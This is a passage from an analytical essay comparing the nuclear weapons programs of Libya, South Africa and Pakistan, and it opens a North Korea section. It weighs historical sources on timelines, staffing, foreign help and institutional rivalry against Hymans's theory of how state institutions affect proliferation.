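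The biggest problem with the comparison is that Libya had less time. Iran took about 19 years from its first deal with Khan to produce enriched uranium. Libya gave up 12 years after its first delivery and six years after centrifuges started arriving in 1997. Iran had no working enrichment plant in 1993 either, six years after its first deal. Montgomery's *Ringing In Proliferation*, written soon after Libya renounced its program, concludes that none of Khan's three customers had significantly shortened its development time. On this evidence, Libya was no slower than Iran at the same stage of its dealings with Khan, though it had been trying to build centrifuges since the early 1980s.

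Libya also lacked equipment and material that even skilled Libyan staff could not have replaced quickly. It never received the section of the processing plant that would have prepared uranium for the centrifuges. The network agreed to provide 20 tonnes of prepared uranium instead, but delivered only about two. Without the remaining centrifuge parts, even an experienced team could not have started the main plant in 2003. Iran had learned to make many of its own parts, so it depended less on each shipment.

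Intelligence services also affected the customers unequally. American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, and in October 2003 authorities seized a cargo of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. They missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had given up the program by then and reported the container to the IAEA. Infiltration ended Libya's supplies before the country had learned to do without them. Agents inside the network could also have tampered with goods, which would make a buyer's staff look less competent than they were. Neither the loss of supplies nor possible tampering explains why three small groups of centrifuges were still unfinished five years after the first deliveries.

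At an event reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the physicist David Albright argued that some Pakistani officials had supported or approved the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. The Pakistani government denies authorizing any of Khan's sales, and neither it nor Khan has offered proof. If Albright is right, North Korea may have had easier access to experienced people, whereas Libya dealt mainly with middlemen who were paid for deliveries.

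The countries' motives also differed. Iran made its first deal during its war with Iraq, and North Korea faced American troops across its border. American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986, but by the late 1990s Libya's leaders were looking for a way to end its isolation.

### Time, commitment and ability

In her 2013 chapter, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the regime's support was always ambivalent and that the program was a hedge against an uncertain future. She also thought it was close to becoming operational, citing an inspectors' estimate that Libya was three to four years from starting the enrichment plant, though it would also have had to find the staff. In 2016 she wrote in War on the Rocks that Libya "never even got close". Her later view seems better supported, because much work would have remained after the plant started, and the staff had not managed to finish a much smaller one.

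Libya's diplomacy supports the view that it was weakly committed to its weapons programs. As early as 1992, it told the United States that it would discuss them. In 1997, the year Braut-Hegghammer gives for the large centrifuge order, Gaddafi signaled that he would compromise over the Lockerbie bombing. In both 1992 and 1999, the United States refused to discuss other subjects until that case was settled. Libya raised the weapons programs again in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and announced on December 19 that it was giving them up.

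Officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 described a regime divided over the bomb. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she reports that radicals, some military men and people with a personal stake in the purchases wanted to keep the program. Their opponents expected sanctions relief to revive the economy. Gaddafi worried that without the bomb he would be more exposed if Western governments backed an uprising against him, as they did in 2011.

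Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Muhammad Matuq, who ran the program in its last years, both told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon. She considers this unrealistic. They may have believed it, which would mean that Gaddafi, like Saddam, did not know how badly the work was going. But by the time of the interviews Libyan officials felt that the West had rewarded them too little, so they also had a reason to exaggerate what they had given up. American officials had reasons to exaggerate too. In December 2003 they wanted a success to offset the failure to find weapons in Iraq. They called the program far more advanced than expected, but in 2005 a presidential commission described Libya as "an inept bungler".

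Most of the unopened boxes arrived in the program's last year, so a shortage of time explains why nobody had opened them. It does not explain Libya's failure in the 1980s, when it had money, an expert and about ten years, and still could not make one centrifuge work. Weak commitment better explains that failure, because a ruler determined to have the bomb could have begun training large numbers of engineers in 1970. But Gaddafi promised Tajura whatever resources it needed, and the committee overseeing it reportedly met every week. He was apparently willing to fund the program but not to build or protect the institutions that could have staffed it.

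Libya could complete a very large engineering project when it was able to hire foreigners openly. Foreign contractors did much of the construction of the Great Man-Made River, which carries water across thousands of kilometers of the country. IAEA inspectors visited parts of it because of persistent rumors that it hid weapons work, and found only a water system. Libya could not openly hire a foreign company to build and run a secret enrichment plant, so it had to supply the workforce itself, and it still did not have one in 2003.

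## South Africa: a small program that produced weapons

South Africa had the trained workforce that Libya never acquired, and it made much of its own equipment. Between 1979 and 1989, a few hundred people completed six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. During this time, foreign sanctions against apartheid restricted what they could buy. The government then dismantled the weapons in secret and did not disclose them publicly until March 1993.

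Most of what scholars know comes from people who ran the program or inspected it. The main official account is a conference paper by Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the dismantling committee. Nic von Wielligh, a nuclear physicist who joined the program in 1975, published a 550-page history with his daughter in 2015. Rabinowitz (2016), in *Review Essay 29*, praised its detail but noticed that pride and nostalgia strongly influenced the story. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the sites for the IAEA in 1993, is more critical in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020).

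Historians have few records to check these accounts against. Officials destroyed most of the program's classified documents in March 1993. The IAEA lost most of its daily inspection records, and a file clerk destroyed some of the rest in 2009.

### A mining country's nuclear industry

South Africa's mines yield large amounts of uranium, mostly as a by-product of other minerals. The government founded an Atomic Energy Board in 1948, and the board began research at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, in 1961. Officials hoped to export enriched uranium, which is worth more than the raw product, but according to Kelley no country would sell them enrichment technology. The board's scientists developed their own process, and in July 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster announced a pilot plant, stressing its peaceful purpose.

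The plant reached full operation in March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In 1994 ISIS, an American research institute that tracks nuclear programs, attributed this success mainly to years of trial and error by scientists and technicians and to the government's continued funding of their work. The staff could not get some equipment abroad, so they had to work out how to make it.

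When the minister of mining authorized research on a "peaceful" explosive device in 1971, the same board gave the job to its Reactor Development Division. The division had spent much of the 1960s developing a South African power reactor, which the board dropped in 1969 in favor of enrichment. The first people to work on the bomb had therefore already worked together for years in a related field.

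In August 1977 Soviet and American intelligence discovered that the board was preparing an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert. South African officials later said they had planned only a rehearsal without fissile material, which is believable because the plant had not yet produced enough. Western governments protested, and Vorster's government abandoned the site. According to the Nuclear Museum, the United Nations Security Council still imposed an arms embargo that November.

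In 1979 the government gave the job of building weapons to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Kelley attributes the change to the board's poor security at the test site. The board, which became part of the Atomic Energy Corporation in 1982, continued to supply the fissile material and carry out theoretical studies. Armscor opened a weapons plant, Circle, in 1981 and hid it inside a vehicle-testing ground.

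### Limited aims

In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy with three stages. At first South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately reveal the weapons to Western governments, above all the United States. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons or test one. Stumpf says the country never went beyond the first stage and never planned to use the weapons in battle. Many members of the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid, did not believe this. They told ISIS that the government would have bombed black Africans to preserve white rule.

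The strategy required only a few weapons that plainly worked. The armed forces, which were fighting a conventional war in Angola, asked for almost nothing, and Kelley thinks they saw the bomb as a liability. In September 1985 P. W. Botha's government limited the program to seven weapons of the simplest kind and stopped work on plutonium for weapons.

Ministers decided when to start, what to build and when to stop. Nobody could remove a complete weapon from the vault unless three ministers and the head of government each entered part of a code. Stumpf describes no deadlines like those Hussein Kamel imposed in Iraq, but as a senior official he had little reason to mention any.

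### Staff and cost

Estimates of the weapons program's staff differ. According to ISIS, the program employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, of whom only 20 built the devices, and 300 by 1989. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) gives about 70 and 230 for the same dates, and about 400 over the program's whole life. Both sets of figures cover only weaponization and exclude the people who enriched the uranium, which was the larger industrial task.

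The university also surveyed former staff and received 118 usable responses. On average, respondents had joined just before turning 30 and stayed seven and a half years. Just over half had degrees, and about a third had technical college diplomas, mostly in engineering. Three-quarters had come from state or semi-state employers, including the arms industry and the Atomic Energy Board, while others had worked in mining or steelmaking. Many of the youngest had studied on scholarships that obliged them to work for the board or for Armscor's missile company. The respondents chose whether to reply, so the percentages are approximate.

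Stumpf puts the cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost much of its dollar value since the early 1980s, so the spending was worth considerably more in dollars when it was made. This narrows the gap with Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars. ISIS reports that the weapons work cost about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end. Ten years at those rates would have cost at most 250 million rand, so Stumpf's total probably includes some of the cost of enrichment, which Kelley calls extremely expensive.

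### Dismantling before disclosure

In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and in September 1989 F. W. de Klerk became president. He wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and the weapons were an obstacle. He gave a written order to destroy them on February 26, 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and returned the last of the uranium from the weapons to the Atomic Energy Corporation that September.

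Stumpf told ISIS that the government kept quiet for so long partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Inspectors soon became suspicious anyway because South Africa had declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts in 1992. After de Klerk's announcement on March 24, 1993, the agency also examined the weapons program. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the quantities of highly enriched uranium and the surviving weapon parts were consistent with South Africa's declarations.

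Sources agree less about how quickly South Africa gave up the option of rebuilding. Stumpf says that the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley says that the weapons, without their uranium, remained intact until 1993 so that the program could restart. The shutdown also strained relations between de Klerk and the staff. Rabinowitz found in von Wielligh's history a deep sense of betrayal at the "brief and awkward speech" in which de Klerk told senior scientists that their work was over. *N. von Wielligh u.a.: The Bomb*, in Connections, also mentions tension between de Klerk and the staff at a social gathering.

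In March 1994, sixteen former employees threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they received larger severance payments. Some later told the University of Pretoria they had been bluffing. Kelley suspects that the Khan network may have benefited from work at the former weapons plant, where underemployed engineers were looking for jobs, but he does not claim to have proof.

### When the program succeeded

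Hymans counts five years, from Vorster's approval in 1974 to the completion of the first device in November 1979. Both dates are open to dispute.

The IAEA and de Klerk describe the 1974 decision as the start of a limited deterrent. Barletta and Ellington quote an American intelligence report that dates a formal weapons program to 1973. Stumpf says the aim remained peaceful until about 1977, and *The ANC and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* also holds that Vorster approved a single peaceful device in 1974 and that the program turned to weapons in 1978. Stumpf's date helps his argument that American pressure backfired, because it puts the decision to build weapons after the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976. If the government already wanted weapons in 1974, the fuel dispute can at most have strengthened its commitment.

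The first device was meant for an underground demonstration, and nobody converted it into a deliverable weapon. Armscor finished a deliverable prototype in 1982, which von Wielligh calls the first military-qualified weapon. But the IAEA dates the first production model that met Armscor's standards to August 1987, and Kelley dates the first fully deliverable weapons to June 1988. The table gives the program's length in years for each combination.

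| Counted as success | From 1971 | From 1974 | From 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration device (1979) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Deliverable prototype (1982) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| First production model, IAEA's date (1987) | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| First production weapons, Kelley's date (1988) | 17 | 14 | 10 |

Hymans's own rule, which requires a test or operational weapons, favors an end date later than 1979. South Africa never announced a test, and a device that only engineers at a test shaft could use was not an operational weapon. An end date of 1987 makes the project 13 years long and raises his average for the later successes from about 17 years to 20. But the 1979 device served the government's strategy, which depended on a demonstration, and India's count ends with its 1974 test, which did not give it a usable weapon either.

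Stumpf says that after 1982 the devices followed "at an orderly pace of less than one per year", matching the supply of uranium. But the IAEA's chronology, which draws on program records, shows that Armscor completed no devices between 1982 and 1987 and then four in about two years. Kelley adds that the uranium stock was growing during that gap. The delay was therefore in weaponization. The IAEA attributes it to demanding safety and security checks, whereas Kelley blames a serious safety defect that left the armed forces without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988. Both explanations can be right, because strict checks can reveal such a defect.

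Kelley describes a program without clear direction, in which scientists, engineers and soldiers worked at cross purposes and delivered weapons only as the war in Angola was ending. But he insists that it did not fail through incompetence, and that it achieved far more with its meager resources than Iraq did with its oil money. The program used people efficiently, and probably money too, but its speed was unremarkable.

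### Foreign help and Israel

Early civil help included training for South Africans abroad and the country's first research reactor, which the United States supplied and which started up in 1965. Asuelime and van Wyk (2016) argue in *British dilemma and hypocrisy in the NPT regime vis-à-vis South Africa* that technological assistance from the established nuclear powers made nonproliferation policy ineffective. After sanctions began, South Africa bought machine tools and other equipment through secret networks. Even so, ISIS judges that South Africa depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did, and Kroenig does not include it among his twelve recipients of sensitive assistance.

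Israel's contribution is harder to assess. In 1977 it supplied tritium, which can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. But according to the IAEA, the South Africans took only a small sample to check its quality and stored the rest until 1987, when they began using it in commercial light sources. Von Wielligh describes cooperation on missiles in the 1980s and thinks it "possible" that the two countries discussed more advanced weapon designs. ISIS found that the available evidence weighed against significant Israeli help with design. If these accounts are accurate, Israel added little to the six devices South Africa built, though it may have contributed more to the missiles that might have carried later weapons. However, South African insiders had reasons to protect a partner and to claim the achievement for themselves.

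On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. The Carter administration officially dismissed it as non-nuclear, but Rabinowitz reports that many experts now believe it was an Israeli test, possibly with South Africa's knowledge. Stumpf denies that South Africa took part and points out that the country's monitoring stations detected no fallout. According to the IAEA, South Africa completed its first device two months after the flash. The historian Richard Rhodes quotes an anonymous source who said that South Africa provided only the location, in which case its scientists might never have known about the test. Even a confirmed Israeli test would not show that Israel helped build South Africa's weapons.

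### Skill, autonomy and modest ambition

Domestic skill is the best-supported explanation for the outcome. The enrichment team learned by doing, and the weapons plant recruited engineers and technicians who had learned their trades elsewhere. This resembles Kemp's picture of states that can rely on their own industry. It is also consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, because experienced people carried know-how between organizations. Kelley says that Circle's engineers had no training in physics and that Armscor shut out the Reactor Development Division. But in the University of Pretoria's survey, 16 of the 34 respondents who had belonged to the division before 1981 moved to Circle that year.

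The evidence on professional autonomy is more complicated. While the scientists controlled the work, they produced a device within a few years of Vorster's approval. After the work moved to Armscor, those left behind lost interest, some quit, and progress slowed. Hymans could cite this as support for his view that loss of control damages a project. But the engineers at Circle also seem to have had considerable control, since the government let them spend years meeting their own safety standards, whereas an engineer under Kamel would have been in trouble for asking for five more years. Autonomy may therefore have improved South Africa's weapons without speeding up their production.

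South Africa's modest aims also contributed a great deal to its success. It chose the easiest kind of weapon, planned only a handful, and did without a nuclear test. A harder project, to produce plutonium and other materials for advanced weapons, had target dates in the 1990s but never got beyond preliminary work. Comparing South Africa's speed or staff with those of states that built more demanding weapons therefore makes its program look more capable than it was. But modest aims alone would not have been enough, since Libya could not get one centrifuge working in the 1980s, however simple the weapon it had in mind.

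### A well-run state for a minority

Kelley calls the program the effort of a white minority of barely four million people ruling 30 million citizens without political rights. Apartheid kept most black South Africans out of the schools and jobs that produced engineers. Armscor further reduced the pool of candidates by giving security clearance only to native-born South Africans with no other citizenship.

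This limits what Hymans's term "legal-rational" can mean here. White officials and scientists had careers, rules and some protection from arbitrary dismissal, while the same state governed the majority by force. His theory can apply to such a state because the experts were among the people it protected, but that is no reason to call the country well governed. A single national score for government capacity does not show this difference in treatment.

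The restricted workforce did not stop the program, probably because weaponization required so few people and the state could move them between its own organizations without recruiting openly. A larger program might have run short of staff. South Africa's average income per head is also a misleading guide to the program's capacity, because it included millions of people whom apartheid kept poor, while the program drew on the schools, universities and industries that served the white minority.

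## Pakistan: success through foreign purchases and two rival institutions

South Africa could draw on an established mining industry, experienced engineers and state careers that outlasted any one minister. Pakistan built the bomb despite starting with little industry, few trained scientists and unstable politics. In *Pakistan* (2012), an essay on the country's political transitions, the retired brigadier Feroz Khan writes that no transfer of power since 1948 had been orderly.

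Much of what scholars know about how Pakistan built the bomb comes from two histories by well-connected Pakistanis. Feroz Khan's *Eating Grass* (2012) relies on interviews with retired officers and scientists. Michael Krepon, who had worked with Feroz Khan for years, treats the book as a semiofficial account in his *Arms Control Today* review, "South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race." He notes that it includes no interview with A. Q. Khan, who ran the laboratory that rivaled the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC). Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022) draws on the papers of his uncle, Munir Ahmad Khan, who headed the PAEC from 1972 to 1991. In her 2023 review, the political scientist C. Christine Fair warns that people who spoke to Ahmed may have expected him to favor his uncle's side. Both books are highly critical of A. Q. Khan, but neither author is neutral.

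### Bhutto's decision

Pakistan considered the bomb for years before committing to it. Feroz Khan calls the 1950s and 1960s the "reluctant phase", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Eating Grass* (2012). Munir Khan, then a reactor engineer at the IAEA, had seen India's nuclear complex at Trombay in 1964. In 1967 he and the physicist Abdus Salam urged President Ayub Khan to acquire plutonium technology as part of a civil power program, arguing that Pakistan could not rely on another country's weapons. Ayub showed little enthusiasm for such proposals, and another review of Ahmed's book adds that the powerful civil service opposed the whole nuclear effort. This opposition is at odds with Hymans's expectation that a professional bureaucracy will protect a weapons program from its ruler.

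Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a minister under Ayub, had wanted the bomb since at least 1965, when he said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get one if India did. In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh, and Bhutto took power. The next month he gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan. According to *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich, 2006), he asked them for a bomb within three years, as the Americans had managed, and promised to spare no expense. Perkovich thinks Bhutto also wanted an asset of his own to balance the power of the army.

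The scientists missed the deadline by more than a decade, but Munir Khan, whom Bhutto had put in charge of the PAEC, kept his post for 19 years. By contrast, Hymans relates that in Iraq in 1987, Hussein Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi how soon a first centrifuge could run. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test run. Bhutto's deadline was also unrealistic, but he does not seem to have enforced it in this way.

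### Two laboratories

Munir Khan told Perkovich years later that he had planned to import civil nuclear plants, learn from them, and build separate ones at home to make a weapon. Cooperation would also train the engineers Pakistan lacked. Perkovich suspects that Pakistan would have used the imported plants directly if it could have got away with it. Either way, the plan depended on willing suppliers, and suppliers became much more cautious after India's nuclear test in May 1974.

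That year A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch firm that worked on centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco, wrote to Bhutto offering his services. They met in December. A. Q. Khan denounced Munir Khan's leadership and his reliance on plutonium, and in January 1976 he came home to lead the enrichment work, bringing stolen centrifuge designs and knowledge of European suppliers. Bhutto soon gave him a laboratory independent of the PAEC, later named Khan Research Laboratories, with its main plant at Kahuta.

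A. Q. Khan claimed that he rescued a stalled project, but Ahmed argues that the PAEC had chosen centrifuges before Khan's letter arrived, and that Bhutto authorized it to set up a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, almost a year before Khan's return. Ahmed accepts that the staff gained confidence from the stolen information and learned from it which materials and equipment they needed. The information was probably worth more than Ahmed's wording suggests, because a team that has chosen a method can still lose years finding out what it requires. But Khan took over people and purchases that the PAEC had already assembled.

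The PAEC meanwhile kept working on plutonium. In 1976 France agreed to supply a large plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, but it withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. According to Ahmed, the PAEC had still learned enough from the long negotiations to help it build a smaller plant of its own, outside international inspection. The PAEC began work on a reactor at Khushab in 1986 and completed it by 1998. Hibbs (2008), in *Pakistan's Bomb*, recalls that after he reported the reactor's existence in 1994, sources in Washington told him that American intelligence had known about the project for about ten years.

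### Buying abroad and learning at home

Buying equipment for a secret industry took a lot of management, and the PAEC did much of it. By the mid-1970s Shafique Ahmad Butt was running its European purchasing from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, under Munir Khan's direct supervision. In 1975 Munir Khan ordered his staff to stockpile everything the enrichment project would need within two years, because he expected suppliers to tighten their rules. Krepon concludes from *Eating Grass* that Butt was at least as important to Pakistan's purchasing as A. Q. Khan. Feroz Khan also attributes Pakistan's purchasing success to foreign bureaucracies that were slow and failed to cooperate with one another.

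The buyers could work this far ahead only because engineers at home could tell them what to order. Libya later bought a complete enrichment plant that A. Q. Khan's network had put together, so the seller had already made most of the technical choices. Pakistan's staff made more of those choices themselves, guided by the stolen designs, and learned about the plant as they assembled it. Libya also helped finance the Pakistani effort, and *Eating Grass* reports estimates of its contribution ranging from $100 million to $500 million.

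Pakistan still had much to learn after buying designs and equipment abroad. In September 1981 an earthquake wrecked about 4,000 centrifuges at Kahuta, after which the laboratory's scientists and army engineers redesigned the machines' supports. A second earthquake in 1983 destroyed hundreds more. Designs from the Netherlands could hardly have prepared the staff for this, and Pakistan seems to have had the trained people and spare parts to rebuild. Munir Khan's PAEC deliberately improvised with local means. A. Q. Khan, in Ahmed's account, looked down on efforts to replace imports with Pakistani technology.

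Pakistan still relied on foreign workshops in the 1980s. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the American envoy Vernon Walters told Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, that Washington knew Pakistani agents were trying to have weapon components made abroad. Zia said the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters was left unsure whether Zia was badly informed or a "superb and patriotic liar". Lying seems more likely, but if Zia did not know, he had the same trouble supervising his experts as Saddam Hussein did.

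### Protection at home and abroad

Zia overthrew Bhutto in 1977 and had him hanged in 1979, but he kept both of Bhutto's nuclear chiefs. The program survived this change of government and several more after Zia's death in 1988, although such changes usually threaten a program that depends on one ruler's enthusiasm.

Historians disagree about how far the army controlled the nuclear program. Ahmed maintains that until 1998 the heads of the PAEC and Khan Research Laboratories reported to the country's chief executive rather than the army chief. But Zia held both offices for eleven years, so the distinction meant little while Pakistan was acquiring the bomb. The elected prime ministers who followed him had less say than he did. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, told Hibbs in 1994 that she was "not in charge" of technical decisions about enrichment, which she left to A. Q. Khan, the PAEC and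 ultimately the military.

The army's backing both helped and hurt the program. Krepon lists purges of Bengalis and Ahmadis, a religious minority, from nuclear work, and he describes Zia's oversight as paranoid and constraining. Hymans expects such behavior from a neopatrimonial state. It did not stop the work, perhaps because Zia never replaced the technical leaders with relatives or favorites who knew nothing about it.

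Pakistan also had unusual luck abroad. The United States cut off aid in 1977 over the nuclear program, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Hibbs contrasts Pakistan with Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on American protection. American officials could walk into laboratories in those two countries and shut down work on plutonium, but they had no such power in Pakistan. He doubts that the United States or anyone else could have ended the program. Perkovich likewise finds no single action that would have stopped it, though he leaves open whether steady pressure of several kinds might have.

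### Whether the rivalry helped

The strongest argument for two institutions is that Pakistan did not have to depend on one route. When France withdrew in 1978, Pakistan was already building the enrichment plant. If Kahuta had failed, the PAEC would still have had people working on plutonium. Ahmed insists that the two routes complemented each other and that only their priority changed over time.

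Competition also gave Pakistan's rulers a second opinion on the nuclear program. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes how Zia played the two Khans against each other, siding first with A. Q. and then with Munir. Each had a strong incentive to point out the other's failures, which partly made up for the lack of independent review that Kampani sees in secret programs. But the rivals were not impartial reviewers. A. Q. Khan used his direct access to Bhutto to disparage the PAEC, and two of Zia's advisers tried to have Munir Khan removed by discrediting the plutonium route.

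The rivalry also wasted effort. Pakistan was short of engineers, yet it divided them between two organizations that both worked on weapons and, later, on missiles. Zia may have moved the work on the bomb itself between them twice for personal reasons. The Newsweek Pakistan commentary *Who Fathered Our Bomb* says that he took it away from the PAEC because he wrongly believed that Munir Khan was an Ahmadi, then took it back from A. Q. Khan, who had angered him by talking publicly about the weapon.

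Iraq had competing enrichment teams too, so competition alone cannot explain Pakistan's success. Pakistan's teams had more time and steadier leadership. Munir Khan ran the PAEC for 19 years, and A. Q. Khan ran his laboratory for about 25. There is good evidence that duplication protected Pakistan against failure, but no published evidence that either institution worked faster because of the other.

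The two institutions were still quarreling when Pakistan tested its weapons. India tested on May 11, 1998, and two days later both institutions asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to let them carry out Pakistan's reply. Samar Mubarakmand of the PAEC promised to be ready in ten days. A. Q. Khan's laboratory asked the PAEC to hand over two bombs, and Khan reportedly wrote to Sharif dismissing his rivals as "carpenters and blacksmiths". The army chief, Jehangir Karamat, chose the PAEC but let Khan and a few colleagues attend. Officials settled who would push the button by choosing a junior scientist, Muhammad Arshad. Pakistan tested on May 28 and 30. Feroz Khan writes that Pakistan tried six designs but used only two complete bombs because it could not spare more. Western analysts doubt that the explosions were as powerful as Pakistan announced.

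### How Khan escaped control

A. Q. Khan had his own laboratory, his own suppliers and access to the head of government, and he became a national hero. This helped him work quickly but also made him hard to supervise. Naya Daur's *Civil-military tensions create enabling environment for nuclear proliferation in Pakistan* (2018) summarizes the scholar Hassan Abbas's explanation that Pakistan had depended heavily on a network of smugglers, who continued and even expanded their business after the country had the bomb, often with Khan's help. They supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea.

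Feroz Khan concludes that the state authorized the purchases but not the later sales, and that officials were shocked to discover how extensive the sales were. Krepon is not entirely convinced, especially about the sales to Iran while Mirza Aslam Beg was army chief. The dispute affects how to interpret the institutional rivalry. If senior officers approved some sales, A. Q. Khan was mainly serving people who were themselves poorly controlled, rather than escaping control. If they did not, the government had let him run a secret institution with little outside checking.

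The government awarded A. Q. Khan its highest civilian honor in 1996 and again in 1999. In 2004 President Pervez Musharraf extracted a public confession from him, which Khan later retracted. Munir Khan received the same honor in 2012, 13 years after his death. Much of the harm the rivalry did to Pakistan as a whole therefore came after it had the weapon, through damage to its reputation and the spread of its technology to other states.

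### What China supplied

American officials suspected that China was helping Pakistan's weapons program long before anyone confirmed it. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports in its 2004 collection on China and Pakistan that China was assisting weapons-related projects in 1977. In 1982 Chinese diplomats refused to give an "unequivocal answer" when American officials asked about this help. A 1983 State Department report, quoted in the Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), concluded that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material "and possibly also nuclear weapon design". According to the Deccan Chronicle's *CIA in 1970s knew about Sino-Pak nuclear cooperation*, documents released later show that the CIA knew by the late 1970s that China was helping with weapon design.

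A. Q. Khan's own account goes much further. Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* reports his claim that a Pakistani military aircraft left western China in 1982 carrying enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. He said Mao Zedong and Bhutto had approved the arrangement years earlier. Khan wrote this under house arrest, and implicating Chinese and Pakistani leaders made his own dealings look less like a private crime. But *Eating Grass* also reports transfers of enriched uranium, equipment and a weapon design, and inspectors found Chinese-language papers among the weapon documents that Libya had bought from Khan's network.

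Taken together, this is strong evidence that China gave substantial help. China has denied it, and Mubarakmand says the Chinese offered only "subtle help" with design. Mubarakmand was defending the PAEC's achievement, as A. Q. Khan was defending his own. A. Q. Khan also says that Pakistan taught Chinese scientists about centrifuges, and Feroz Khan appears to agree. If so, Pakistan was by then a useful technical partner, which Libya never became.

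The evidence on how much time China saved Pakistan is much weaker. A. Q. Khan claimed that the Chinese uranium stayed in storage until 1985, by which time Pakistan could enrich its own. If so, the uranium was an emergency reserve, and the equipment and advice for Pakistan's own plants probably mattered more. Chinese help continued until at least 1995, when, according to the National Security Archive, a Chinese firm sold parts for the enrichment program, possibly without the central government's approval.

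### When Pakistan had a bomb

| Year | Event | Years after the Multan meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | China delivers weapons-grade uranium, by A. Q. Khan's account | 10 |
| 1987 | Pakistan reaches a basic capability, in Perkovich's judgment | 15 |
| 1990 | The United States stops certifying that Pakistan has no nuclear device; Hymans ends the project here | 18 |
| 1998 | Pakistan tests | 26 |

The 1982 delivery would have given Pakistan material without a proven ability to make it into a weapon, so 1982 is too early to count as the date of success. The choice between 1987 and 1990 is harder. American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, or else cut off aid. Presidents certified this from 1986 to 1989, and some officials felt that doing so distorted the intelligence beyond recognition. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan,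 President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying. His decision may therefore reflect American interests more than any advance in Pakistan that year.

For this reason, 1987 looks like the better date for a first capability. Using it makes little difference to the general trend, since Hymans's average for the later successes falls only from 17.3 years to 16.3. Pakistan's project would still have taken twice as long as the average early one. The 1998 test is a poor measure of technical progress, because Pakistan tested within about two weeks of India's tests and had evidently been waiting for a political reason to do so.

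### Hymans's reading and the case against it

Hymans counts Pakistan as a neopatrimonial state that succeeded slowly. He insists in McAllister and colleagues that "institutions are not destiny", so one success does not refute his claim about tendencies. Pakistan's purges, political favoritism and feuding laboratories also resemble the behavior he describes, and could easily have delayed its program by years.

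Ahmed's book supports a different reading. According to Quwa, a defense publication, he argues that Egypt, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya faced comparable threats but never had Pakistan's lasting coalition of like-minded scientists, engineers and politicians. Taiwan is a poor example because the United States shut its program down, but the comparison with Iraq and Libya is more convincing. Pakistan's state was generally weak, but its nuclear institutions lasted for decades under the same leaders. A national score for government capacity therefore misses what mattered most, as it does for South Africa.

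This reading undermines the macro level of Hymans's theory more than the micro level. The scientists had his three marks of good management: money, considerable control over their work and, after the defeat of 1971, a strong national motive. The introduction to *Eating Grass* describes a "motivated cadre of weaponeers" that outlasted political change. Hymans has trouble explaining why a state with such disorderly politics produced these conditions. The most likely answer is fear of India, which gave both civilian and military rulers a reason to keep the experts at work. If so, political will played a larger part in Pakistan's success than Hymans allows, though this does not explain the delay.

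India also complicates Hymans's theory. He credits it with strong legal-rational institutions, and it tested a device after ten years. But in the same review, Krepon discusses a book by the retired Indian admiral Verghese Koithara, who complains that India's defense scientists made dubious technical claims and kept military officers at a distance. India announced a command system for its weapons three years after Pakistan did. Autonomy may have helped Indian scientists build a device quickly, but Koithara's account suggests it also let them keep the weapons from the officers who would have to use them.

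## North Korea: a personal dictatorship that built an arsenal slowly

Pakistan's nuclear chiefs kept their posts through changes of government, whereas in North Korea one family has ruled since 1948, and no court, parliament or independent profession limits what it can do. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices and assembled dozens of warheads, although it was much poorer than Iraq or Libya. By Hymans's reasoning, a state ruled this way should have botched its nuclear program.

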